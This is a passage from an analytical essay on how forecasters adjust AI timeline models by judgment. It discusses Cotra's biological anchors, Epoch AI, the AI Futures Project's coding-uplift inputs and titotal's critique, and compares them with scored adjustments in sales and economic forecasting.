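Doubling labour alone raises research effort by a third. A forecaster adjusting by hand might assume that every further doubling also adds a third, so a hundred times the labour would give 6.8 times the effort. The formula gives less than twice the effort, because the shortage of computing power gets worse as labour grows.

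The formula still contains judgment, because someone must decide how far extra labour can make up for missing chips. But critics can compare that decision with companies' experiment budgets and rates of progress. "Most" is unhelpful here, because users of the AI Futures Project's model need to know which of Davidson and Houlden's factors still require a correction.

### Epoch AI's disclaimers and weights

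Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model starts from scaling laws, which relate an AI system's errors to its size and training data. It uses them to estimate how much computation would produce scientific writing that an expert could hardly distinguish from a human's. The model gave transformative AI a 57% chance of arriving by 2030, with a median date of 2029. Its developers presented this result as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict, and warned readers not to treat it as their all-things-considered view.

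Despite the disclaimer, the model still relied on judgment. Several inputs came from polls of Epoch AI's own staff. The developers also considered their estimate of the required computation an upper bound, so they multiplied its distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. For example, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30, which brings the date forward by two to three years at the model's central growth rates. This adjustment is a fudge factor, because the developers explained why they lowered the estimate but not why they chose five-sevenths.

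The modellers kept a public log of changes to the model, including a bug fix and revised growth rates. But they didn't publish their own dates beside the model's, so a reader who took the disclaimer seriously couldn't tell whether they thought 2029 was too early by one year or by twenty.

Epoch AI's literature review treated models and personal forecasts separately. Staff judged how likely each model was to be essentially accurate and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Among the forecasters, they gave the largest weight, 0.40, to Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record. Metaculus received 0.23 and Cotra 0.17.

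The combined models gave a 27% probability by 2050, and the combined forecasters gave 57%. Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities but the forecasters' odds. This difference in method doesn't explain the gap, because averaging the models' odds as well gives about 24%. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the forecasters rejected the models' methods or accepted them but used different inputs.

The two lists also overlap. One includes Cotra's biological anchors model, with a median of 2052, and the other includes her personal forecast, with a median of 2040. Karnofsky, whose median was 2060, also relied on her model. Averaging the two lists would therefore count biological anchors several times. Epoch AI kept them separate, treating the models as material for a starting estimate and the personal forecasts as closer to a final view.

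### Yudkowsky's charge and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that a method like Cotra's has enough free choices to produce whatever date feels comfortable. He cited "Platt's Law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and wondered what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had brought a 2020 forecast so close to 2050.

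Yudkowsky also thought the comparison with biology was worthless. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky objected that brains, evolution and AI researchers use computation so differently that you can't infer how much one needs from how much another needs. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts.

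Karnofsky replied that Cotra's calculation gives a loose upper limit, because once a brute-force route is affordable, somebody can take it or find a cheaper one. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on modern deep learning being the method that succeeds. He had made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Yudkowsky had already answered in his essay that the limit holds only if the brute-force route works at all, which he doubted. Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would work.

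Karnofsky also denied that the method leads people to thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and several people he knew had settled on fifteen or less after reading the same analysis. In the comments, a reader fitted a line to past AI forecasts and found it matched Platt's Law poorly. Leaving out predictions beyond 2100 made the match much better, though the reader admitted the cut-off was arbitrary.

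Cotra's text supports Yudkowsky's point about how much freedom the modeller has. One study found that the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition task halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with halving times of two to three and a half years, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this choice. Over ten years, the requirement falls about 180-fold if it halves every 16 months, but only tenfold if it halves every three years.

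Cotra's model gave very different results with other people's inputs. Kokotajlo recalls changing her parameters to the values he believed and getting a median of around 2030. Median inputs from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest, gave a probability of transformative AI by 2050 less than half as high as Cotra's. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the contestants' own dates were later than those the model produced from their inputs. Karnofsky's remark about fifteen and forty years is a fair answer to Platt's Law, but in making it he concedes that the method leaves a lot undetermined.

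The text doesn't show that Cotra used this freedom to reach a date she was comfortable with. She told Filan that giving every anchor the same weight produced a similar median, so her choice of weights doesn't explain why it fell near 2050. Equal weights did change the probabilities for the next five and ten years, which mattered because Open Philanthropy cared most about early arrival. The check also couldn't test assumptions that all the anchors share, such as how fast spending would grow. Scott Alexander noted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that her median no longer looks plausible, but that isn't evidence that she tuned the model to produce it.

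Yudkowsky was mistaken to suggest that Cotra had ignored new methods, since she discussed them and gave reasons for keeping her estimate. However, Karnofsky's defence doesn't fit how she used the calculation. If it gives a late limit, the best estimate should be earlier than 2052 unless something offsets the difference. Cotra offset it by judging, without measurement, that the omissions cancel out. Karnofsky attributed this judgment partly to a generic "burden of proof" on anyone who predicts something so dramatic. The charge of tuning is hardest to answer here, because this step doesn't appear as a number in the model.

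Karnofsky wrote that he applied more of this conservative adjustment than Cotra did. A reader objected that the burden of proof probably runs the other way when people decide what to do, because preparing early does less harm than preparing late if the forecast is wrong. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acted as though transformative AI were 10 to 15 years away. So he kept his plans separate from his forecast, but the forecast still included an allowance for the burden of proof, and he didn't state its size.

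### The costs of each practice

An open adjustment is easy to make, and a reader who distrusts it can go back to the model's date. But the forecaster then has two published dates and may be tempted to remember whichever did better. Naming one in advance as the forecast to score would prevent this. Forecasters also don't have to revisit the adjustment, as Lifland's repeated paragraph on data shortages showed.

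Building a factor into the model takes more work and can introduce new mistakes. The *AI 2027* bug, for example, affected the speed-up that modellers had wanted to stop guessing. A modeller can also put a factor in the wrong place. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, from 2022, Marius Hobbhahn changed Cotra's anchor weights to allow for wars, pandemics and unknown unknowns. He advised readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. Once a weight partly reflects the risk of war, modellers can't check it against a better estimate of the computation AI needs.

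A disclaimer is easy to add, but readers may use the number anyway. Yudkowsky (2025) argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Cotra's thirty-year median had effectively controlled Open Philanthropy's funding despite its caveats. He recalled staff telling him to expect decisions based on roughly that view, and invited people to prove him wrong. Toby Ord replied with eight forecasts he had collected in 2017 from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median forecast was 2034. These forecasts are good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford researchers shared the later dates, but they don't show which forecast guided Open Philanthropy's grants.

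Modellers who add a disclaimer could reduce the confusion by also publishing their own median. Karnofsky gave a median of 2060, eight years later than that of Cotra's model, so readers could at least see how much he disagreed with it.

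## Adjustments hidden in a model's inputs

A forecaster who publishes a model's output unchanged may still have adjusted the forecast by choosing the inputs. Such an adjustment is harder to notice because there is usually no earlier figure to compare with. In August 2026 Kokotajlo openly moved the combined date for Automated Coder (AC) by one month. His choice of inputs had already moved the result of one of the calculations behind that date by about a year.

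### The coding-uplift calculation

The calculation extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues tracked the gain, which is uplift minus one, and assumed that it doubles at a steady rate until AC arrives. If u is today's uplift, A the uplift at AC and D the doubling time in months:

months until AC = D × log₂[(A − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x at AC and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model, in which the gain grows faster as AC approaches, gave October 2027 by the same method.

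The estimate of the doubling time started from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, a group drawn from the heaviest users of the company's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25x. In April 2026, a different group reported an average of 4x. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the April group was using Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. The AI Futures Project re-dated the survey to when the trend would have produced a model that good, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that uplift grows more slowly.

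Greenblatt had privately given Kokotajlo an estimate of 1.7x for today's uplift to AI research labour as a whole, and Kokotajlo presumed that the uplift to coding alone would be higher. The table also shows the lowest and highest figures in the evidence, 1.04x and 4x.

| Coding uplift today | Doublings to reach 20x | Months to AC, doubling every 5 months | Months to AC, doubling every 3.5 months |
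|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | 31 |
| 2x | 4.25 | 21 | 15 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | 9 |

A forecaster who accepted the 4x survey and the 3.5-month doubling time would expect AC in nine months, around May 2027. Kokotajlo's inputs give 21 months. The extra year is a discount, although it isn't listed anywhere as an adjustment. Some discount is reasonable because staff probably do exaggerate, but readers who saw only the one-month change to the output would have missed nearly all of his judgment and thought it moved the forecast earlier. The group replaced its August forecasts in November, after METR estimated how much AI was accelerating research.

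The uplift needed for AC has a fairly small effect on the timeline. It was 32x in the full model's median case, but Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x because the model does not account for the possibility that AI could complete coding tasks less efficiently than humans do. Using 32x instead adds only three and a half months. By comparison, Lifland's 2025 range for the time horizon of a superhuman coder covered almost 14 doublings, or about five years at the pace he assumed.

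However, trying different values of A can't show whether any value is right. One reader of the August update asked how a speed-up could be converted into a willingness to fire every programmer. A company with a 20x uplift would fall to a twentieth of its output if it lost AI. It would rather lose its engineers only if AI working alone could produce more than that twentieth. If every project still needs an engineer to plan it, AI alone produces nothing and the company keeps its engineers, whether the uplift is 20x or 200x. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing everything. That is plausible, but the surveys don't test this assumption about how automation proceeds.

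The revenue method contains another downward adjustment. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors used a median current growth rate of five to seven times a year because they expected growth to slow soon. They also used this input to allow for things the method leaves out, such as profit margins and the share of chips that serve customers. Revenue takes 12 months to multiply by ten at the historical rate, 14 months at sevenfold a year and 17 months at fivefold, so the lower rates lengthen the time needed to reach a given revenue target by roughly 20–40%. A forecaster who allows for a slowdown here and then delays the output because trends may slow counts the slowdown twice.

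### Six curves through the same data

The shape of a trend can matter more than any measured number. In December 2025 Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend in his own forecast with a steady exponential one and kept everything else the same. The date for AC moved five years later, to 2034. A steady trend with a four-month doubling time, the faster pace of recent years, gave 2030. He doubted that he should hold the other inputs fixed, since someone who believes in a steady trend might also choose a different time horizon for AC.

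A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal had made this kind of sensitivity the centre of a long critique in June 2025. It examined the code and documentation for the superhuman-coder forecasts in *AI 2027*. Because each doubling in the original accelerating trend took 10% less time than the last, their lengths add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

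The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, before counting any help from AI in research, regardless of where it starts or how long a horizon the milestone requires. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The forecasters had given ranges to most inputs, but not to the 10%.

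Titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's data, each with a plausible argument about which points to trust, to show how little the data could narrow the choice of curve.

| Assumption about the trend | Date when AI reaches Lifland's ten-year horizon |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 |
| Accelerating trend with Jurkovic's median inputs | End of 2026 |
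| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, fitted to the whole record | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2035 |
| Progress soon levels off | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The first date has since passed without a superhuman coder, which is evidence against the most extreme curve but leaves most of the range open.

Another complaint was that judgment had replaced a fitted result in the "benchmarks and gaps" model. The documentation described an S-shaped curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, that projected AI would reach a top score between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation didn't use this projection. Lifland entered a range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic entered one from August 2025 to November 2026. The documentation listed these ranges in a table, but a reader could easily have assumed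 that they came from the curve.

The curve also depended on a guess about its ceiling, which the forecasters set at 2.0, a third above their estimate of the best human score. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve levelled off close to the scores AI had already achieved and never reached that estimate.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, said it made no sense to use a curve that levels off at 0.5 when known solutions to the tasks score 1.0, and that he strongly favoured adjusting inputs by intuition on top of quantitative modelling. He was right about the ceiling. Data from the early part of an S-shaped curve are a poor guide to where it will flatten, and a forecaster who knows that higher scores are possible should use that knowledge. But the resulting date is a personal forecast informed by a benchmark, and the documentation should have made that clear. Lifland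 agreed to make this clearer, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

Lifland conceded that the formula for the accelerating trend was a fairly arbitrary choice, but he found titotal's gentler curve less plausible. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it is weak support for an acceleration of 10% per doubling that starts immediately. He also said that without any built-in acceleration, his model still gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. His updated model replaced the fixed 10% per doubling with a range and often delayed the start of the acceleration.

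A commenter then said more bluntly that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to support the forecasters' intuitions. Lifland answered that he had tried not to do this but probably had implicitly, to some extent, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. He said the modelling had also changed his and Kokotajlo's minds. The commenter thought one "might as well draw the graph by hand" if the forecaster picks the function and sets its parameters by feel, and the result is very sensitive to those parameters.

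That goes too far, because nobody can test a hand-drawn graph by changing one assumption. titotal could find the 45-month limit only because the forecasters had written down a rule. But the commenter was right about the kind of evidence the model provides. If the date depends mostly on an input that someone chose by feel, it deserves about as much weight as that person's intuition. The commenter gave the forecasters' intuitions some weight, and objected mainly that they were made to look like an extrapolation.

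titotal also ran the model backwards, which is a good way of exposing a poor input. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research a little in 2025. Extended back to 2022, its formula implied that research in 2025 was about 66% faster than it had been then, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3–30%. No one had chosen the 66%. It followed from a formula that the forecasters had checked only in the forward direction.

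### Discounting what engineers report

Self-reported uplift is unusual among these inputs because researchers can check it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, with AI allowed on tasks chosen at random. The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

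This measured error can be applied to other surveys in more than one way. The programmers felt 1.25 times as fast but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's 4x by 1.5 gives 2.7x. The error can also be measured in time saved, which the programmers overstated by 39 percentage points. An uplift of 4x means a saving of 75%, and subtracting 39 points leaves 36%, or an uplift of 1.6x. AC is 17 months away with an uplift of 2.7x and 25 months away with 1.6x, compared with Kokotajlo's 21. His choice of 2x is therefore about the right size if Anthropic's staff misjudge themselves as badly as those programmers did with much weaker tools, but it isn't known whether they do.

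The 1.04x figure comes from METR's follow-up experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown. The true effect was probably larger, because METR found that 30–50% of the programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and people, using values that deliberately favour a high speed-up, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. So the missing tasks and people alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between 1.04x and 2x. The better argument for 2x is that AI improved a great deal between late 2025 and August 2026, and that staff at an AI company use it more skilfully.

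AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but would never have built it by hand. Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10x or more. METR was able to look at the resulting work in two of these cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group.

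The same survey gives a very different growth rate from Anthropic's. The median respondent remembered a 1.3x uplift in value in March 2025, reported 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The gain above 1x therefore doubled about every seven months in the first year, and is forecast to double every 20 months in the next. With 2x as today's uplift, the AC formula gives 29 months at the first rate and more than seven years at the second. The respondents were mostly outside AI companies and were estimating value, so neither doubling time can simply replace Kokotajlo's 5 months. But the choice of survey moves the date by more than most published adjustments do.

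A discount should treat earlier and later reports alike. The AI Futures Project argued that a bias towards exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias had grown. This is correct if staff always overstate the gain by the same proportion. But Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for August means that he cut the gain reported in April from 3 to at most 1. Extending his 5-month doubling time backwards gives about 1.2x for September 2025, almost exactly what the surveyed staff had reported. His inputs therefore imply that the September group hardly exaggerated and the April group exaggerated at least threefold. This could be true, since the groups were different. If he had applied the same discount to both surveys, uplift would have grown as fast as in the raw data, and he would have needed another reason to assume slower growth.

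Output offers a check that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this meant for researchers by assuming that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The obvious objection is that AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's first experiment, programmers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and researcher uplift to roughly 2x. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5x, though others at METR disagreed. The discount is well disciplined because the 1.8 comes from a measurement and Anthropic could replace it with its own data.

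In Kwa's simplest model, the coding uplift equals the rise in code output. Even after the correction for length, this gives an uplift of 4.4x, more than double Kokotajlo's input, and puts AC about a year away. This method can still overstate the uplift if engineers write a lot of code that hardly matters. Epoch AI gave the same caution about its analysis of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex project. An AI judge estimated that on 8% of their working days in mid-2026, they merged code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treated such estimates only as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

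Tadepalli approached the question through what researchers would give up. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported uplift had reached 12x by October 2026. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much they would sacrifice to use its best AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Greenblatt has suggested that research speed is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If a researcher would accept a 30% cut in computing power, the gain from AI must make up for it:

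(1/0.70)^(0.45/0.55) = 1.34

The staffing answer gives nearly the same result if research speed is proportional to the square root of headcount, an assumption that also reproduces Tadepalli's other figures. Losing 40% of the staff then slows research by a factor of 1/√0.6, or 1.29, so both answers imply that AI speeds researchers up by about 1.3 times. By the same reasoning, a researcher whom AI makes 7 times faster would rather lose 98% of colleagues or 91% of experimental computing power than lose AI, which Tadepalli thought few would accept. Tadepalli also suspected that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since someone who says "12 times" might hesitate to say "1,100% more".

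The 1.3x figure needs two corrections before it can be compared with Kokotajlo's 2x. First, it measures the speedup over GPT-5.2 rather than over having no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 2x. Second, it covers all of a researcher's work rather than just coding. If half of that work is coding, as Kwa assumes, a researcher uplift of 1.3x corresponds to a coding uplift of about 1.7x, which puts AC 24 months away, only three months later than Kokotajlo's inputs do. Putting 1.3x directly into the formula would give 30 months.

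Another advantage of OpenAI's question is that AC is itself defined by a trade-off. If a company regularly asked how many of its software engineers it would give up rather than lose all access to AI, the answers would track progress towards AC directly, and forecasters wouldn't have to guess what uplift corresponds to AC.

### Blind inputs, agreeing anchors and editable models

In August, the AI Futures Project tried to limit tuning by setting inputs without looking at the results, except in the case Lifland disclosed. Kokotajlo said he guessed the inputs without working out their effect, and the group calculated the dates afterwards. This prevents a forecaster from adjusting an input until the date looks right, but it is less effective when the forecaster knows the model well. In the uplift formula, halving today's gain always delays AC by one doubling time, and an experienced modeller can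 tell without running the model that a longer doubling time means a later date.

Setting inputs blind also can't keep a general impression of progress out of them. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one because the AI model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that brings AC forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 may well have been good evidence that AC was closer, but a model's current performance is a strange reason to change how long a task AC must be able to do, unless it reveals something about how test tasks relate to real work. If the forecaster simply feels that AC is nearer, adjusting the output would be more honest, because readers could see the adjustment.

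Using several methods is a stronger safeguard in principle. Kokotajlo wrote that the group's three methods, or "anchors", had produced their similar dates "independently". If each method typically misses by about a year and the errors are independent, the chance that all three dates fall within six months of one another is only about 7%. If one person's sense of when AC will arrive has influenced all the inputs, agreement that close might happen half the time. Close agreement between rough methods is therefore better evidence of a common source than of accuracy, and an error in that source would move all three dates together.

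The anchors share a model as well as a forecaster. Each anchor sets only how capable an AI must be to count as AC. The AI Futures Model then estimates when AI will become that capable, using the same projections of computing power and research staff for every anchor. Those projections predate the rise in Halstead's expectations for AI investment, and an error in them would affect the results from every anchor. Forecasts from different people aren't fully independent either, since Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time.

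Disagreement between the anchors would have been more informative. If uplift had pointed to 2027 and revenue to 2032, the group would have had to find out which input was wrong or which measure was a poor guide to AC. Readers of the August update had already suggested why revenue might be a poor guide. It could keep rising without any improvement in AI because chip suppliers finance their own customers, or it could stall while AI keeps improving because competition drives prices down.

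Publishing a model that anyone can edit lets other people measure the effect of its builders' tuning, though it doesn't prevent that tuning. The AI Futures Project's website allows visitors to replace its model's inputs, and the group also released a small app for the uplift formula. titotal's work on the published *AI 2027* code led Lifland to drop one of his arguments for acceleration and correct a misleading graph. Critics seldom examine a model that closely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's models, even though small changes to some inputs can move the dates from Cotra's by decades. An editable model also makes it easy for visitors to adjust the inputs until the date looks right, with no record of what they tried first.

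The group could make its anchors more independent by giving each one to a different person. One forecaster would set the uplift inputs, another the revenue inputs and a third the time-horizon inputs, and each would write down their reasons before seeing anyone else's numbers. The anchors would still share the projections of computing power, but they could no longer agree just because one person had chosen the other inputs to fit a hunch.

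## Evidence from fields where adjusted forecasts have been scored

Sales planners and economists have adjusted their models' forecasts for decades, and researchers have been able to compare the original and adjusted forecasts with what happened, unlike with AI timelines. The adjustments usually improved accuracy on average, but by less than the forecasters believed, and many were too large.

### Sales forecasts at four companies

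Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software extrapolated a product's past sales, and staff then decided whether to adjust the forecast for a promotion, a price change or other news. In three of the four companies, their adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average.

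The size of the errors depended heavily on the direction of the change. The table gives errors as a percentage of actual sales. The figures come from an earlier paper on the four companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006).

| What staff did | Average error, software | Average error, after change | Median error, software | Median error, after change |
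|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised forecast | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Manufacturers, lowered forecast | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| Retailer, raised forecast | 32% | 65% | 21% | 43% |
| Retailer, lowered forecast | 41% | 29% | 25% | 21% |

When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly, but the average error rose by about ten points because a few bad increases added very large errors. When they lowered one, the average error fell by 20 points. Overall, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 points, the figure Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. They add that banning increases would have improved this to over 20 points, but that figure seems to be the average for lowered forecasts only. Averaged over all the forecasts that staff changed, the reduction would be about nine points.

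Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments to forecasts were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales came in below the software's figure. The researchers checked whether staff had been right about a promotion and wrong only about the month, but found no sign of this.

Large changes were more often in the right direction than small ones. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people need nerve to make a large change, so they make one only when they have solid information, whereas they make many small changes to show that they are doing their job.

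Banning small changes didn't improve accuracy, even though the size of a change was a clue to how much the staff knew. Fildes and colleagues tested such a ban by cancelling the smallest half of the changes in a set of forecasts they had set aside for the purpose. For the manufacturers' lowered forecasts, the average error rose from 30% to 36%. The small cuts had mostly been in the right direction, and the ban didn't affect the large increases that did the most damage.

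The retailer's results look very poor partly because its staff often raised a forecast to the amount of stock that would cover all but the most extreme demand, and still called the result a forecast. Kokotajlo's wish to "err on the side of caution" carries the same risk of presenting a cautious figure as a forecast.

The newest review, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to human judgment. It reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Again, increases were more likely to do harm and large cuts were the most useful. The review found only weak evidence that staff made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Staff seemed to respond more to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

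### Averaging the model and the manager

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch tried the simpler method of combining a statistical model's forecast with a manager's. The combination did better than either alone on all five business forecasting problems they studied. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% improvement. They also assessed a rule of thumb that weights the model and the manager equally.

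Averaging works to the extent that the two forecasts make different mistakes. Suppose both have errors of the same typical size. If r is the correlation between the errors, then:

error of the average = error of one forecast × √[(1 + r)/2]

The average of the two forecasts has an error 29% smaller than either one if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only 5% smaller if r = 0.8.

The planners at the four companies saw the software's forecast before choosing their own, so averaging the two would halve every change they made. Fildes and colleagues tried this on the forecasts they had set aside. At the manufacturers, halving the increases reduced their average error from 43% to 38%, but halving the cuts raised theirs from 30% to 49%. It worked better to estimate from past results how much weight to give each company's adjustments, separately for increases and cuts. That reduced the average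 error to 33% for increases and 29% for cuts. But the corrected increases were still no more accurate on average than the software's unadjusted forecasts.

### Economists and their models

Economic forecasts are closer to AI timelines, because the models are large and the forecasters know the models' weaknesses well. In a 1990 study, Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the published forecasts of four prominent forecasters with the unadjusted forecasts from their models. The adjustments improved 62% of the 841 forecasts for the following quarter, which covered 21 measures such as interest rates, prices and imports.

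McNees also measured whether the adjustments were the right size:

J = (published forecast − model's forecast) / (actual outcome − model's forecast)

If the model predicts growth of 2%, the economist publishes 3% and growth turns out to be 4%, J is 0.5. The published forecast is exactly right when J is 1, and it is more accurate than the model's when J is between 0 and 2. In the 841 cases, 46% of the adjustments were in the right direction but too small, 17% overshot but still improved the forecast, 11% overshot enough to make it worse, and 26% were in the wrong direction. A smaller adjustment would therefore have been better in 54% of cases. McNees concluded that forecasters should keep adjusting but should usually give their adjustments less weight.

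This gives a simple way to score a timeline adjustment. In April 2025, Lifland's later model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and his own date was 2030. If 2030 means the middle of the year, the midpoint between the two dates is September 2029. The adjustment would count as a success if the superhuman coder arrived after that.

The adjustments did best where forecasters had newer information than their models. They improved 90% of the forecasts of short-term interest rates for the next quarter, because the models ran on quarterly data while forecasters could look up the current rate. They improved only 36% of the forecasts of imports, for which reliable figures arrived late. But adjustments also helped with corporate profits, which companies report after a long delay, so newer information doesn't explain all of the results.

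The advantage of adjusting shrank at longer horizons. Adjustments reduced the typical error in 54 of 71 combinations of forecaster and measure at one quarter ahead, and in 45 of 71 at two years. For one forecaster, the share of forecasts that adjustments improved fell from 68% to 33%. McNees treated the long-range results as tentative because he had only three years of data and the two-year forecasts overlapped. These results are still the most relevant part of the study for AI timelines, which usually concern events more than a quarter away.

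### Meehl's broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a clear case for overriding a formula. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The forecaster should then disregard the equation.

The broken leg is a good reason to adjust the forecast because it has several features that most reasons lack. The doctor is certain that the leg is broken. Its effect on a trip to the cinema is nearly certain too, and predicting that effect requires no disputed theory. Broken legs are also too rare in past data for the equation to account for them. The fact also determines the size of the adjustment, since the 90% chance of going should fall to nearly zero.

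Meehl was mostly sceptical of overriding formulas, because people see exceptions like the broken leg too often. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed studies in which clinicians could depart from a statistical prediction when they thought a patient was an exception. The clinicians identified too many exceptions, and more of their corrections were wrong than right. The planners who raised so many sales forecasts that should have been lowered made a similar mistake.

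Some reasons for adjusting AI timelines resemble a broken leg. If an invasion stopped production at TSMC's factories in Taiwan, a forecaster shouldn't wait for the effect to appear in the trend in time horizons. The bug in the *AI 2027* code was also a good reason to adjust once someone had found it, because Lifland and Jurkovic could then estimate its effect. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is a weaker reason because its range was so wide, but it concerned something that had already happened.

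A future shortage of training data doesn't fit Meehl's case, because forecasters disagree about whether it will happen and how much it would matter. It may still deserve some weight, as a probability inside the forecast. Halstead's "unknown unknowns" are even further from Meehl's case, because by definition the forecaster has no particular fact to point to. Any justification for adjusting for them has to come from how often similar models have been wrong.

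### Corrections based on past overruns

Builders' forecasts are wrong so regularly that governments correct them with published percentages. The method, reference class forecasting, is most closely associated with Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how the forecaster chooses a group of similar completed projects, works out the distribution of their overruns, and uses it to correct the new estimate. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

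The first use was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners estimated the cost at £320 million, and the correction raised this to £400 million, a figure with a 20% risk of overrun. A planner who accepted a 50% risk would have chosen a lower figure from the same distribution, so the correction included a decision about risk as well as a forecast. Edinburgh never built that line as planned. The tram it opened in 2014 followed only part of the proposed network and cost £776 million, so it isn't a fair test of the £400 million figure. Flyvbjerg does caution, however, that past projects may fail to predict an unprecedented outcome.

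The UK Treasury publishes percentages for time as well as money. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives an example of a specialist hospital that planners expect to take 28 months to build. For unusual buildings, the starting correction is 39%, the average overrun in past projects at the same stage of planning:

28 × 1.39 = 38.9 months

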